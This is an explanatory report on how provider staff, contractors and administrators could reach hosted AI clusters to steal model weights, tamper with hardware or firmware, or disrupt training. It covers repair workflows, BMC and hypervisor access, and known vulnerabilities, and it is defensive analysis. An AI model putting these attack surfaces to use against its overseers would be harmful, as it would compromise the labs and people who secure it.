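# Data-center technicians, cloud administrators and contractors as a route into hosted AI clusters

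## Who can reach a hosted AI cluster, and what they could take or damage

A hosted AI cluster is a large group of connected computers that one company, the lab, uses to train or run its AI models and that another company, the provider, houses, owns or administers. Microsoft, Google and Oracle act as providers to other firms, as do landlords who rent out little more than floor space, power and cooling. Provider staff are all the people who work for or through a provider, including agency workers, subcontractors and the field engineers whom equipment makers send to fix their own products. The lab hires none of these people, yet some can open the machines, and others can log in to the systems that control the cluster, though they may never see the building.

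The most valuable thing in such a cluster is usually a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, according to the American research organization RAND (2024). Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

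### The machines, and where the weights sit

An AI cluster does its arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. Several accelerators sit in or beside a host server, an ordinary computer that runs an operating system and sends them work. Storage systems hold the training data and the saved copies of the model. A fast internal network connects the servers so that thousands of accelerators can work on one model.

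The provider starts, configures, updates and repairs machines through networks and software called the management plane. Much of this plane connects to baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A BMC is a small computer on a server's motherboard that controls the server independently of its operating system, so a technician can use it to restart a server whose operating system has crashed. For the same reason, the operating system's security settings do not restrict the BMC.

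At rest, the weights are files on storage, including backups and training checkpoints. In transit, they cross a network, for instance when a lab moves a model between sites or loads it onto the accelerators. In use, they sit in the accelerators' memory, normally unencrypted, because the chips compute with the plain numbers. If a lab encrypts its storage and keeps the keys elsewhere, someone who steals a drive is unlikely to be able to read the weights. But that encryption doesn't protect the memory of a running accelerator. It also doesn't stop someone with physical access from planting a device that later records a password or key, which is why RAND considers encryption alone insufficient against such a person.

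Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, that some weights were still stored on researchers' own laptops, and expected labs to confine them to data centers. That would prevent leaks from laptops but make security depend more on the people who work in the data centers.

A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which helps defenders somewhat because they take longer to steal. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to copy over a link of one gigabit per second, and about six months if something in the path caps the flow at one megabit per second.

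### Four ways to host a cluster

The number of outsiders who can reach these parts depends on what the lab rents. In colocation, the lab rents space, power and cooling in someone else's building and brings hardware that it owns or leases. If a cable fails, the lab can send its own engineer or pay for remote hands, a service in which on-site technicians do physical work on customers' equipment on request.

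With bare-metal rental, the lab rents whole servers and installs its own operating system, while the provider keeps the management plane. With virtual machines, the provider also runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into several virtual ones and controls them. The lab administers only what is inside its own virtual machines. In a managed service, the provider also runs the software that serves the model, so a lab that sells its model through a cloud company's interface may have to place the weights in systems that the company's engineers run.

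| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Who enters the room | Who administers the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colocation | The lab, or a firm that leases to it | Lab engineers, the provider's facility staff, remote hands, contractors | The lab, usually including the BMCs |
| Bare-metal servers | The provider | The provider's technicians and contractors | The lab, from the operating system up; the provider runs the management plane |
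| Virtual machines | The provider | The provider's technicians and contractors | The lab, inside its virtual machines; the provider runs the hypervisor and management plane |
| Managed service | The provider | The provider's technicians and contractors | The provider, for nearly everything |

Apart from the lab's own engineers, the people in the data hall hardly change from one hosting arrangement to the next, but the number of people elsewhere with privileged access grows. Privileged access means rights to change, inspect or override systems that ordinary users don't have. Arrangements can also be combined. A cloud company may rent its halls from a colocation landlord and sell virtual machines inside them, and the lab then depends on the landlord's staff without a contract with the landlord.

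Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found that companies ran 46% of their computing workloads in third-party facilities and 44% in their own data centers, the first time in the survey's history that outside facilities led. These figures cover corporate computing in general, but Donnellan and colleagues expect AI to push more work toward cloud companies.

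### Who works there

Data center technicians replace failed parts and cables, and at colocation sites they or their colleagues do the remote-hands work. For repairs they can't do, the equipment maker sends a field engineer with parts and diagnostic software. Site reliability engineers and support agents are among those who log in from elsewhere. Site reliability engineers keep a service running and often hold administrative rights over production systems. Support agents answer customers and may be able to reset an account or view its settings. A provider can withhold administrative rights from an engineer until a job requires them, then grant just-in-time access for that one task and a short period.

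Many others enter the building for work unrelated to computers, including electricians, cooling contractors, guards, cleaners and construction crews. RAND lists maintenance and cleaning among the ways to reach a server, even if the service doesn't involve the sensitive system, as long as it brings someone into the room. *People risks for users* (2023), guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, describes a typical site as having relatively few of the operator's own staff, who work among customers' engineers and outside contractors for security, cleaning and maintenance. According to Microsoft's *Datacenter jobs fact sheet* (2021), running a data center requires more than 27 types of job, and building one requires more than 40.

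Published headcounts for large sites vary at least fivefold. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) puts the usual range at dozens to a few hundred workers once a large site is running. Fortune (2026) cites a U.S. Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs for a typical data center. Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* gives 200 permanent jobs for Google's planned 500-megawatt campus in Kansas City.

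AI sites can need far more workers. Microsoft (2026) counted nearly 550 full-time workers in June 2026 at Fairwater, its AI data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and expected about 800 once a second building opens. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026), an Oracle senior vice president, puts the number of people per site at typically more than a thousand and expects nearly 8,000 hires across four states. Microsoft's count of nearly 550 is more reliable because those people already work on site, whereas Oracle was making its case to local communities and counting jobs that do not exist yet.

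Construction crews stay on site after the first cluster starts up. Nearly 10,000 construction workers contributed to the first Fairwater building over two years, and crews are now laying foundations and raising steel beside it for the building due in 2028. Fortune describes AI campuses as never really finished, with regular waves of short-term jobs as owners add phases and refit older halls.

Microsoft does not say how many of Fairwater's permanent posts go to agency workers. Industry representatives told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit body, in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them on contract, but that estimate is for ordinary data centers. Fairwater did have agency technicians in February 2026, when the staffing firm TEKsystems cut its team there "effective immediately". One of those dismissed had moved from the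 East Coast and lasted four weeks, according to TMJ4's *Microsoft data center layoffs leave workers stunned after relocating for tech jobs*.

That spring, the contractor Milestone Technologies gave notice to 66 workers at a site on Meta's campus in Prineville, Oregon, according to *Prineville data center with connection to Meta will lay off 66* (Ziegler, 2026). Meta called this a change of vendors and told the radio station KLCC that it planned to rehire most of the staff through another firm (Ziegler, 2026). Many of the same people may therefore return to the same machines under an employer that is new to them.

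DCD's *Underpaid and overworked*, a trade-press investigation, reports that agencies already filled almost all entry-level technician jobs at Google's data centers around 2021, on three-month contracts that they could extend for up to two years. If every three-month contract went to a new person, 25 posts would bring 100 people through the halls in a year. Extensions reduce that number, but nobody stayed past the second year without a break of at least six months.

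In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Hiring Survey Findings* (2025), 57% of operators said turnover was highest among junior and mid-level operations staff. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 53% of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates. Short contracts give a provider less time to get to know each technician, though they don't make anyone dishonest. Each new arrival must also be screened, which means checking the person's identity, history and circumstances before and during access.

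### The argument about shared buildings

Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, a September Lawfare article, that these short-term workers are a national security risk. Shah is a former Commerce Department official and Feldman a former AI engineer for federal agencies. Colocation, they write, assumes that tenants cannot reach into each other's racks, but people swap servers constantly, and they are often local contractors on short engagements. A tenant or technician who is regularly in the building could get past keycard doors, cameras and access logs to plant a surveillance device or replace a component with an altered one.

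Shah and Feldman think this is much easier overseas, away from American oversight. In Southeast Asia, American and Chinese firms compete for the same scarce space, and landlords rarely disclose who else is on the floor. Shah and Feldman want baseline standards for controlling facility access, screening personnel and vetting hardware that enters a building, and they want labs to find out who their neighbors are. A January 2025 U.S. rule would have required, among other things, that model weights sit on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman describe the rule as effectively dead.

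They cite no case of a contractor doing this to an AI lab. The danger from other tenants in a shared building also seems narrower than they suggest. By their count, colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, about one operator in seven had any rack drawing more than 50 kilowatts, the range in which AI training and other high-performance computing dominate. The point about contractors is stronger because it does not depend on a shared building. Agency technicians also came and went at Fairwater, which is Microsoft's own campus.

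### What they could take or damage

Copying the weights does the most lasting harm, because no one can recall a copy. Thiergart points out that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training the lab added before release, and that the lab loses all control over who uses the model and for what. A reliability engineer with broad access rights may be able to reach the decrypted file, but a cleaner would at least need help from someone with technical skill.

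The cluster also holds training secrets and user data. Training secrets are the methods that make one lab's models better than another's. Thiergart notes that they can be just a couple of lines of code, so a limit on outgoing data that would catch terabytes of weights would miss them. User data means the prompts, documents and answers that pass through the machines while the model serves customers. This data shares memory with the weights. LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw that became public in January 2024, let a malicious program read data from GPU memory on the same machine, and RAND lists both weights and response data among what it might expose.

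Tampering means altering hardware, firmware, software, training data or weights. It can prepare for a later theft, as when a replaced part sends information out, or it can be the goal itself. Thiergart worries about covert sabotage that is very hard to detect and at first only reduces performance and wastes a lab's resources, while rivals are racing to automate AI research.

Disruption takes the least skill. An electrician who couldn't open a file of model weights can still shut down a cluster. In a survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 56% of operators who had an outage in the previous three years said power was the primary cause of their most damaging one. Cooling was second, at 13%. The survey covered outages in general, not sabotage, but the results indicate how much operators depend on contractors who never touch a server.

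### How a person becomes the route

Insiders may act alone, out of greed, grievance or conviction, or because someone has bribed or threatened them. RAND warns that the target may not recognize a bribe, because the person offering it can hide which state or company is behind the approach and tell a story that suits the target's views. For example, a technician may think the job is a paid product trial. Threats can also target family members, or start with a small favor that gives someone leverage over the person who did it.

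An adversary can also plant someone. RAND treats this as a costly method, in which an intelligence service trains a candidate long before a sensitive post opens. That description fits a senior engineer better than a junior technician, who would need far less preparation. One of the Google employees who trained agency workers told DCD that a newcomer needs about a month to reach a basic level. An adversary can also deceive an honest worker into carrying out a request that only looks genuine.

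Provider staff may also act on orders. A state can compel a provider through its laws, and a provider's managers can tell staff to cooperate, with or without the lab's knowledge. RAND lists access approved by an organization's own leaders as a separate kind of attack. It also reports that on the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. Screening staff offers little protection against orders, since a technician who obeys may be loyal and law-abiding. The lab has to rely on limits that hold even when everyone at the provider is willing to comply.

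### RAND's Security Levels

RAND proposed five Security Levels to match defenses to attackers of different strength, each defined by the attacks a system could probably withstand. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops most professionals who make an opportunistic or moderate effort, SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. SL5 is for top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL2 includes guards who control the data center, as well as a visitor log. SL3 adds multiparty authorization for sensitive access, the software form of the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to be present for a sensitive act or approve it. SL4 adds confidential computing, which runs a workload in a hardware-protected area that the host's software cannot read. The lab can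 check this arrangement before it releases a key by using attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which device and software are running. SL5 requires supervision for everyone who enters, so even cleared staff have something like an escort, an authorized person who accompanies and watches them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet possible, and in May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

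The scale includes insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND names them as one of the biggest risks for a system that stops at SL2. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible it is to break in physically or recruit staff, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. NPSA defines an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. The definition covers contractors, suppliers and customers. People disagree about whether a lab's security commitments treat a provider's technician as an insider in this sense.

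## What hands-on repair work exposes

Most technicians who handle the hardware in a hosted cluster are there to repair it. A training job that spans thousands of accelerators usually stops when one of them fails, so the lab and the provider both want a faulty server removed from the job at once and back in use soon after. Every repair gives someone a legitimate reason to have physical access to an open server.

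### One repair from alert to disposal

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google runs such repairs in more than 50 of its machine-learning clusters. Google owns the machines its technicians repair there, but a provider's technicians do much the same work on machines that a lab rents.

Suppose two of the eight GPUs in a server stop responding. Monitoring software detects the errors and takes the server offline. Before anyone goes near the rack, everyone who can read the alert knows which machine failed and how. That group can include people at several companies. In the 504-GPU cluster that Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes, five companies shared the monitoring data, including the storage supplier and the Korean arm of the chipmaker Nvidia. Sharing it helped them find a storage bottleneck that none of them could have isolated alone. The alert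 is the first record, and it should include the time and the server's serial number.

Automated tests then run for many hours. A server contains more than 100 parts that a technician can replace, and Google's diagnosis software identifies those most likely to be faulty. When several GPUs stop being detected at once, in about three-quarters of cases the software recommends repairing the connection they share. The resulting ticket gives the server's location and the work required, but doesn't need to name the lab or the AI model. It should link to the alert that prompted it, because a ticket without an underlying fault may be a false repair request.

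Someone must then authorize the work. In colocation, the customer approves any entry to its cage, the fenced area around its racks, according to the Uptime Institute report *Physical security* (Heslin and Lawrence, 2019). With rented servers, the provider can approve the work without asking the lab, which may notice only that a machine has gone offline. Before anyone opens the case, the lab should move its work off the server and withdraw the keys to the server's drives. The authorization should name the approver, the technician, the machine and the permitted hours.

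On the way in, the technician can see rack labels, cable routes and other customers' equipment. Heslin and Lawrence describe work orders that restrict staff and vendors to listed areas, and some sites add an escort. Badge logs and camera footage show who entered and when. A list of the parts the technician brought in is just as useful, because it can also show what the technician should take out.

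Technicians start with the least invasive fix. For a processor fault, Google's plan is to unplug and reconnect the part, then replace it, then replace the motherboard. Opening the case also puts the drives and service ports within reach, while other servers in the same rack are still running. The repair record should list each part removed or added by serial number. Wen and colleagues mention that Google's repair data contains some wrongly recorded actions. They treat these errors as noise in a training set, but the errors also matter for security, because a log may list a part as reconnected when someone actually fitted a new one. Software that reads the serial numbers when the server restarts can check the record without relying on the technician's account.

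The server then goes through the tests again. If it fails, the technician returns to carry out the next step in the plan, and expert technicians take over after a set number of rounds. Better diagnosis can therefore reduce physical access. Google's new software handled 94% of faults on one type of GPU server automatically, up from 83% under the old rules. During testing the machine should hold no weights, although the technician may have a live console. The test results should include the version of each component's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it.

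Even when the broken part is a cable, which holds no data, the drives beside it may hold some. Before the server returns to service, the lab or provider should compare the server's parts and firmware with the list from before the repair, and only then release the keys. The closed ticket should show who accepted any differences. The failed part goes to a storeroom, the manufacturer, a reseller or a shredder, and its serial number should stay on record until someone confirms that the part was returned or destroyed.

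### How often people must go in

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the best-known failure count, 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. That is nearly eight a day. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 a day.

Newer figures fall on both sides of that estimate. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 GPUs in late 2025, which scales to about 61 a day at 100,000 GPUs, though the sample is small. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that scales to about 29 a day at 100,000 GPUs. The same paper also gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes at that size, or 80 a day, which is almost three times as many.

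Many interruptions need no visit from a technician. During the Llama 3 run, automation handled all but three without significant manual work. But that count only covers keeping the job running. Software can switch the job from a faulty server to a healthy one, but someone still has to replace any failed part by hand.

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware cleared 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures had error codes that call for restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months. Engineers had stopped the job on purpose to change code or data in 17.3% of them, while disk faults and GPU memory errors together made up less than 0.5%. More hardware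 faults may be hidden in the largest category, errors in the software that runs programs on Nvidia GPUs.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to whole servers, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 8 to 21 failed servers a day. Another estimate starts from 47 interruptions and subtracts those that a restart would clear. That leaves 13 to 36, some of which need only a reboot or a software fix. Between 10 and 30 hands-on repairs a day seems a fair guess. The number of visits may differ, because some repairs take several visits and others can be done in the same one.

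Hands-on access is probably greatest when a cluster is new. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on training an open language model, describes an initial test period on two clusters that uncovered poorly seated cables and required close work with the hardware vendors. The machines may hold few model weights at that point, but a device planted then could still be there when the weights arrive.

A provider with enough spare capacity can leave a broken server offline until a scheduled shift with known staff. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects, from two and a half years of errors on a large research system, that operators would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover GPU failures. Waiting leaves hardware idle, and Google built its diagnosis software to shorten such delays.

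### What physical contact exposes

The ranking below starts with what a technician could most easily exploit during an ordinary repair. Secure boot means a machine checks the digital signature on its startup software before running it. Port locking means disabling or blocking unused connections, or requiring a login on them. Tamper detection covers seals, switches and sensors that show when someone has opened a case or changed a part.

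| What contact exposes, easiest first | Disk encryption | Secure boot | Port locking | Tamper detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage drives | Strong limit if the keys are elsewhere | No protection after removal | No protection after removal | Can reveal removal |
| Console and service ports | Little help once the drives are unlocked | Limits unapproved startup software | Strong limit on closed ports | Can reveal some new devices |
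| Network cabling | No protection for data in transit | No protection | Limits new devices, but not a tap on an existing link | May reveal a break in the connection |
| Firmware | No protection | Strong limit for the code it checks | Limits changes through service ports | Can reveal an opened case or a changed part |
| Running memory | No protection | Little help against physical reading | Limits access through some ports | Can raise an alarm or shut the machine down |

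Drives are the first concern because technicians routinely remove them and they keep their contents without power. A solid-state drive traps electric charge in insulated cells, where it can stay for months or years, and a hard disk stores data as magnetized spots. Accelerator memory is a form of DRAM, which holds each bit as charge in a capacitor that leaks and must be refreshed many times a second. Without power, the contents normally fade within seconds, though cold slows the loss. An accelerator unplugged and sent for repair therefore arrives without the weights, but it may still carry firmware and settings in small permanent memory chips.

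What a stolen drive holds depends on how the lab stores its files. Kim and colleagues describe some training systems that save checkpoints on local disks and others that keep them in another server's memory. In the Meta system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the GPUs usually write checkpoints to remote storage every 100 training steps. Large storage systems generally split files across many drives, so one drive often holds only fragments. But a server that answers customers' requests may keep a whole smaller model on its own drive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls a checkpoint "a portable copy of the model" and finds that existing standards don't protect checkpoint systems well enough. A cap on outgoing network traffic doesn't slow someone who carries the drive out.

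Console and service ports rank next because they can give someone control of a server whose drives are already unlocked. Technicians need some of these ports for repairs, so a provider can't seal them all. It can instead open a port for one repair ticket and close it afterward.

The risk from access to cabling depends largely on which cable it is. Lablup's cluster has physically separate networks for computation, storage and management. A tap on the storage network could capture checkpoints, whereas a connection to the management network could provide a path to the BMCs of many servers. Encrypting the traffic limits what a tap reveals, but none of the four protections in the table encrypts it. Causing disruption is much easier because it only requires pulling out a cable.

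Tampering with firmware takes more preparation than stealing a drive, but the change can survive reinstalling the operating system. Secure boot on the main processor doesn't necessarily check the code in a network card, a drive or the BMC. Even an accidental fault in a minor part can stop training. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of drive failures to a firmware bug that left the drives in read-only mode.

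Repair work is least likely to expose the memory of a running server, although that memory holds the weights in readable form. A faulty server's work should have moved elsewhere before a technician opens it, and the memory of neighboring servers is harder to read without stopping them. Reading live memory generally takes special equipment, such as a device on the connection between processor and memory. Each server in Lablup's cluster has about 1.5 terabytes of accelerator memory, so one server may hold only part of a very large model.

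Tamper detection is weaker during repairs because honest technicians also set off the alarm when they open the case. The alarm is useful only if someone compares it with the repair ticket and asks why, for instance, a cable repair set off the sensor on a drive bay.

### Parts that leave the building

A removed part can expose data long after the technician has finished. Failed drives may go back to the manufacturer under warranty, and working ones may go to a reseller when the owner upgrades. Overwriting a drive before it leaves doesn't always work, because a drive stuck in read-only mode can't be overwritten but may still be readable. If the lab encrypted the drive and kept the only key elsewhere, it can destroy the key instead. Otherwise the safest course is to keep the drive on site until someone shreds it.

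Morgan Stanley closed two American data centers in 2016 and learned about missing equipment the following year, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed the bank to say he had bought one of its hard drives, according to Fortune's *Morgan Stanley fined 35 million after customer data auctioned off online* (2022). According to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's press release *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022), the bank had hired a moving and storage company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. The movers sold thousands of devices to another firm, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customer data still on them.

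The bank never recovered most of the devices. In a separate program to replace servers at local offices, it found that 42 were missing, all of which might have held unencrypted customer data. The office equipment could encrypt its contents, but the bank had left the feature off for years. The SEC's case concerned the data of about 15 million customers, and the bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

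The OCC (2020), a U.S. banking regulator, had already fined the bank $60 million over the two data centers, partly because it had not properly assessed the risks of subcontracting. Schroeder (2020), in *Morgan Stanley to pay $60 million penalty for insufficient oversight*, adds that the bank had kept no proper inventory of the customer data. Without such an inventory, an owner may not know that a drive is missing until someone who bought it gets in touch.

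Four solid-state drives disappeared from the German software company SAP's data center in Walldorf in November 2022. An SAP employee later bought one on eBay and found that it held personal records of more than 100 colleagues, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Lost SSD from SAP data center found on eBay*. Investigators found that nobody physically checked people leaving the data center, although the company classed it as a secure location. Tech Newsday's *Missing SAP solid-state drive (SSD) disks found on eBay* (2023) reports that someone had moved the drives to an unsecured building in the headquarters complex, where a thief took them. The other three drives were still missing, and the incident was the fifth such loss from SAP's European data centers in two years.

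Neither case involved model weights or rented AI servers. The same failures could still expose a lab's data, because drives pass through storerooms and subcontractors in much the same way whatever is on them. Working encryption would have greatly reduced the harm in both cases, even with the careless handling.

### Contractors who work on power and cooling

Electricians and cooling contractors could sometimes shut down a cluster without entering the building. Heslin and Lawrence note that generators, cooling towers and utility substations often stand in relatively open parts of a site. Inside, contractors work on batteries, chillers and the switches that move the load between power sources. Many halls have an emergency power-off control, which must be easy to reach because it protects people by cutting the electricity quickly.

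Heslin and Lawrence attribute more than 60% of data center outages to human error, such as triggering the emergency power-off or servicing the wrong equipment. In nearly 20 years of incident reports, the Uptime Institute had recorded no outages caused by malicious action. But the record ends in 2019, before the largest AI clusters existed, and Heslin and Lawrence acknowledge that some of the errors could have been unauthorized actions.

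Cooling and power faults cause few of the recorded interruptions to training runs. Cooling caused two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list, and power supplies caused three of the 419 in the Llama 3 run. These figures mostly count single faults that software could work around. Someone who shuts down a whole hall disables thousands of accelerators at once, along with the spares in that hall.

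Backup equipment on separate power and cooling paths limits what one contractor can do, provided the same person doesn't work on both on the same day. Spreading a training job across buildings may also help. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into 10 to 20 groups of GPUs, each within one data center, and when a group fails the others keep training. They designed this for failed GPUs and servers, so it may not cope as well with the loss of a building.

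Official guidance on AI clusters doesn't yet cover these contractors. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the U.S. standards agency NIST, deals with the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and personnel to a related initiative.

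## What a provider's administrative tools can reach

An administrator who logs in to the management plane may reach thousands of servers at once and may do so from another country, while a technician has to be in the building and usually works on one server at a time. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a break-in to the management plane can spread across a whole cluster, and advises operators to treat it as a "Tier-0" network, the class that gets the strongest protection.

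Guo and Tomlinson describe a management zone from which administrators configure the servers, storage, network and user identities. The same zone handles monitoring and auditing, so the people who run the machines may also control the records of their own actions.

What the lab rents determines which tools stay in the provider's hands. The table shows the usual division, though contracts vary.

| Tool | Colocation | Bare-metal servers | Virtual machines | Managed service |
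| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMC and remote console | Lab, usually | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Firmware updates | Lab, usually | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Machine imaging | Lab | Provider, though the lab may supply the image | Provider for the host, lab for its virtual machines | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Lab, if it uses one | Lab, if it uses one | Provider | Provider |
| Network controllers | Lab inside its cage, provider or carrier outside | Provider | Provider | Provider |
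| Accelerator-fabric controllers | Lab | Provider, usually | Provider | Provider |
| Storage and snapshots | Lab | Lab for drives in the server, provider for network storage | Provider | Provider |
| Cluster scheduler | Lab | Either | Either | Provider |
| Identity and key services | Lab | Both | Both | Provider, though the lab may keep some keys |
| Support console | Provider, for tickets and entry requests | Provider | Provider | Provider |

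The provider's reach grows most between colocation and bare metal, when the lab gives up most of the tools beneath the operating system. With virtual machines, the provider also controls all of the storage and the hypervisor, which is the tool best suited to reading a running system unnoticed.

### The controller beneath the operating system

According to *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Moore, 2026), a single login to a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) gives access to the server's keyboard and screen, its power switch, the disk it starts from and its firmware updates. The BMC has its own processor, memory and user accounts, and it runs whenever the server has mains power, even if the server is switched off.

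An administrator can read hardware logs and whatever appears on the console, change how the server starts, or switch it off. The lab would notice a restart, but in a cluster with dozens of interruptions a day, it could easily mistake the restart for a fault. The lab probably wouldn't notice someone watching the console, because any record of that login is on the BMC.

Some BMCs can also read the server's main memory without the operating system detecting it. Moore cites 2019 research that used an older HPE controller to recover encryption keys, through a 16-megabyte window into memory, from a machine that ransomware had locked. That window is far too small for a frontier model's weights, but more than large enough for the key to a disk that holds them. On some other servers, the host's settings can block this kind of access.

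Many sites also have console servers, which connect to the serial ports of other equipment so that engineers can reach it when the normal network is down. *Compromising the Out-of-Band Management Plane* (Cerne, November 2026) described a flaw in one Opengear model that let an outsider take over the console server and reach every device attached to it. Opengear has fixed the flaw. An administrator with a valid login to a console server can reach the attached devices by design, although they may require their own passwords.

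BMC software has a poor security record. In June 2025 the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC product, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw on the list and gave full administrative access without a password, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. In April 2026 Cisco patched a similar flaw in its own server controllers (Network World, *Cisco fixes critical IMC auth bypass present in many products*, 2026). *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a September post with the same title as Moore's talk, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, open-source software that Moore says also runs on the largest cloud companies' machines.

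Moore's team scanned about 125,000 management devices on the public internet and examined a similar number in corporate inventories. An attacker could take over 23% of the internet devices and 29% of the corporate ones without a password, up from 2% and 8% before the team included the flaws it had newly found. More than a fifth of the internet addresses were decoys, so the 23% figure is too low for real devices. Neither group is a sample of AI clusters.

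Direct evidence about AI hosting is limited. A May 2026 scan by the security firm Lava found more than 36,000 BMCs on the internet with a 13-year-old flaw, according to Plumb (2026) in Network World. BTW Media reports that two of the servers belonged to an unnamed GPU provider, which later fixed them.

Most of Moore's 123 findings work only for someone who already has a valid login, so they are less of a concern with outsiders than with provider staff, who may have one. runZero, the company Moore founded, advises operators to isolate BMCs from the internet and restrict them to a dedicated management network. This is sound advice against outsiders, but it does less to protect against administrators, who work on that network.

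### Firmware and machine images

Firmware update tools can replace the built-in software on thousands of machines. They can install code that runs beneath the operating system, though they don't show an administrator the weights. The lab may see a restart and a new version number, but the version number proves little because the firmware itself supplies it. Moore cites iLOBleed, malicious firmware that researchers found on HPE servers in 2021, which faked upgrades while staying in place.

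Servers normally check a manufacturer's signature before accepting new firmware, which limits what an administrator can install, but the check sometimes fails. The security firm Binarly found two flaws in Supermicro motherboards, one left by an incomplete patch, that let attackers install malicious firmware remotely, according to *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, October 2026) reported that an exploit was circulating for a flaw in UEFI, the firmware that starts a server before its operating system loads.

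Bare-metal rental adds another difficulty because successive customers use the same server. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) points out that a machine may already have had dozens of "owners" with direct control of its hardware. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, as The Register (2019) noted, but it also tested the danger on IBM's SoftLayer cloud. It rented a server, made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC's firmware and added a BMC account, then returned the server and rented it again. IBM's cleaning process had deleted the account but left the altered firmware in place.

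Eclypsium called the weakness Cloudborne. SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* reported that IBM issued a firmware update and rated the problem low severity. According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium replied that it still had unauthorized access on the morning of February 26, 2019, after the reported fix. An Eclypsium vice president told Data Center Knowledge that the same thing could happen at any cloud provider.

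Cloudborne was about one customer attacking the next. According to Moore, bare-metal providers now disable the internal channel through which a server's operating system can take control of its BMC. This blocks one route for customers, but the provider can still reach the BMC itself. A lab that rents a server still relies on the provider to wipe the firmware properly and to be honest about whether it did.

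Machine imaging automatically installs an operating system on an empty server from a master copy, called an image. An administrator who alters the image can put an unwanted program on every server that receives it. The lab can supply its own image and compare the installed files with the original, but the provider's software still installs the image.

Imaging tools also connect to BMCs, because they have to restart machines. In July 2026 OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, an open-source imaging tool. Someone with permission only to deploy a machine could use Ironic to send commands to that machine's BMC. A provider may therefore give an engineer more access than it intended.

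### Why holding every password isn't enough

Suppose a lab rents bare-metal servers, sets all the operating-system passwords itself and gives none to the provider. Whoever controls the BMC can still restart a server with a different operating system that doesn't check those passwords. If the lab has encrypted the disks and keeps the keys elsewhere, the intruder still can't read the files. But the server needs the keys to do useful work, so an altered startup program could wait for the lab to supply them. The lab can reduce this risk by using attestation to check the startup software before releasing a key.

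With virtual machines, the provider doesn't need to restart anything. The hypervisor allocates each virtual machine's memory and can normally read all of it, including passwords, disk keys and weights on their way to an accelerator. It can also pause a virtual machine, copy its state or shut it down. The lab would see a shutdown and might notice a pause as a jump in the clock. It would have almost no way to notice a copy, because its monitoring software runs inside the virtual machine.

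Accelerator memory is harder to reach because the hypervisor usually assigns the whole device to the virtual machine. But the hypervisor still controls how the device connects to the server, and the weights generally pass through main memory before reaching the device. Confidential computing aims to block the hypervisor's access through either route, and a later section examines how well it works.

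Several hypervisors usually share one administration tool, such as VMware's vCenter, so a single account can control many hosts. Guo and Tomlinson also warn of attackers who escape from a virtual machine into the host beneath it. Hypervisor administrators don't need to do this because they already have access to the host.

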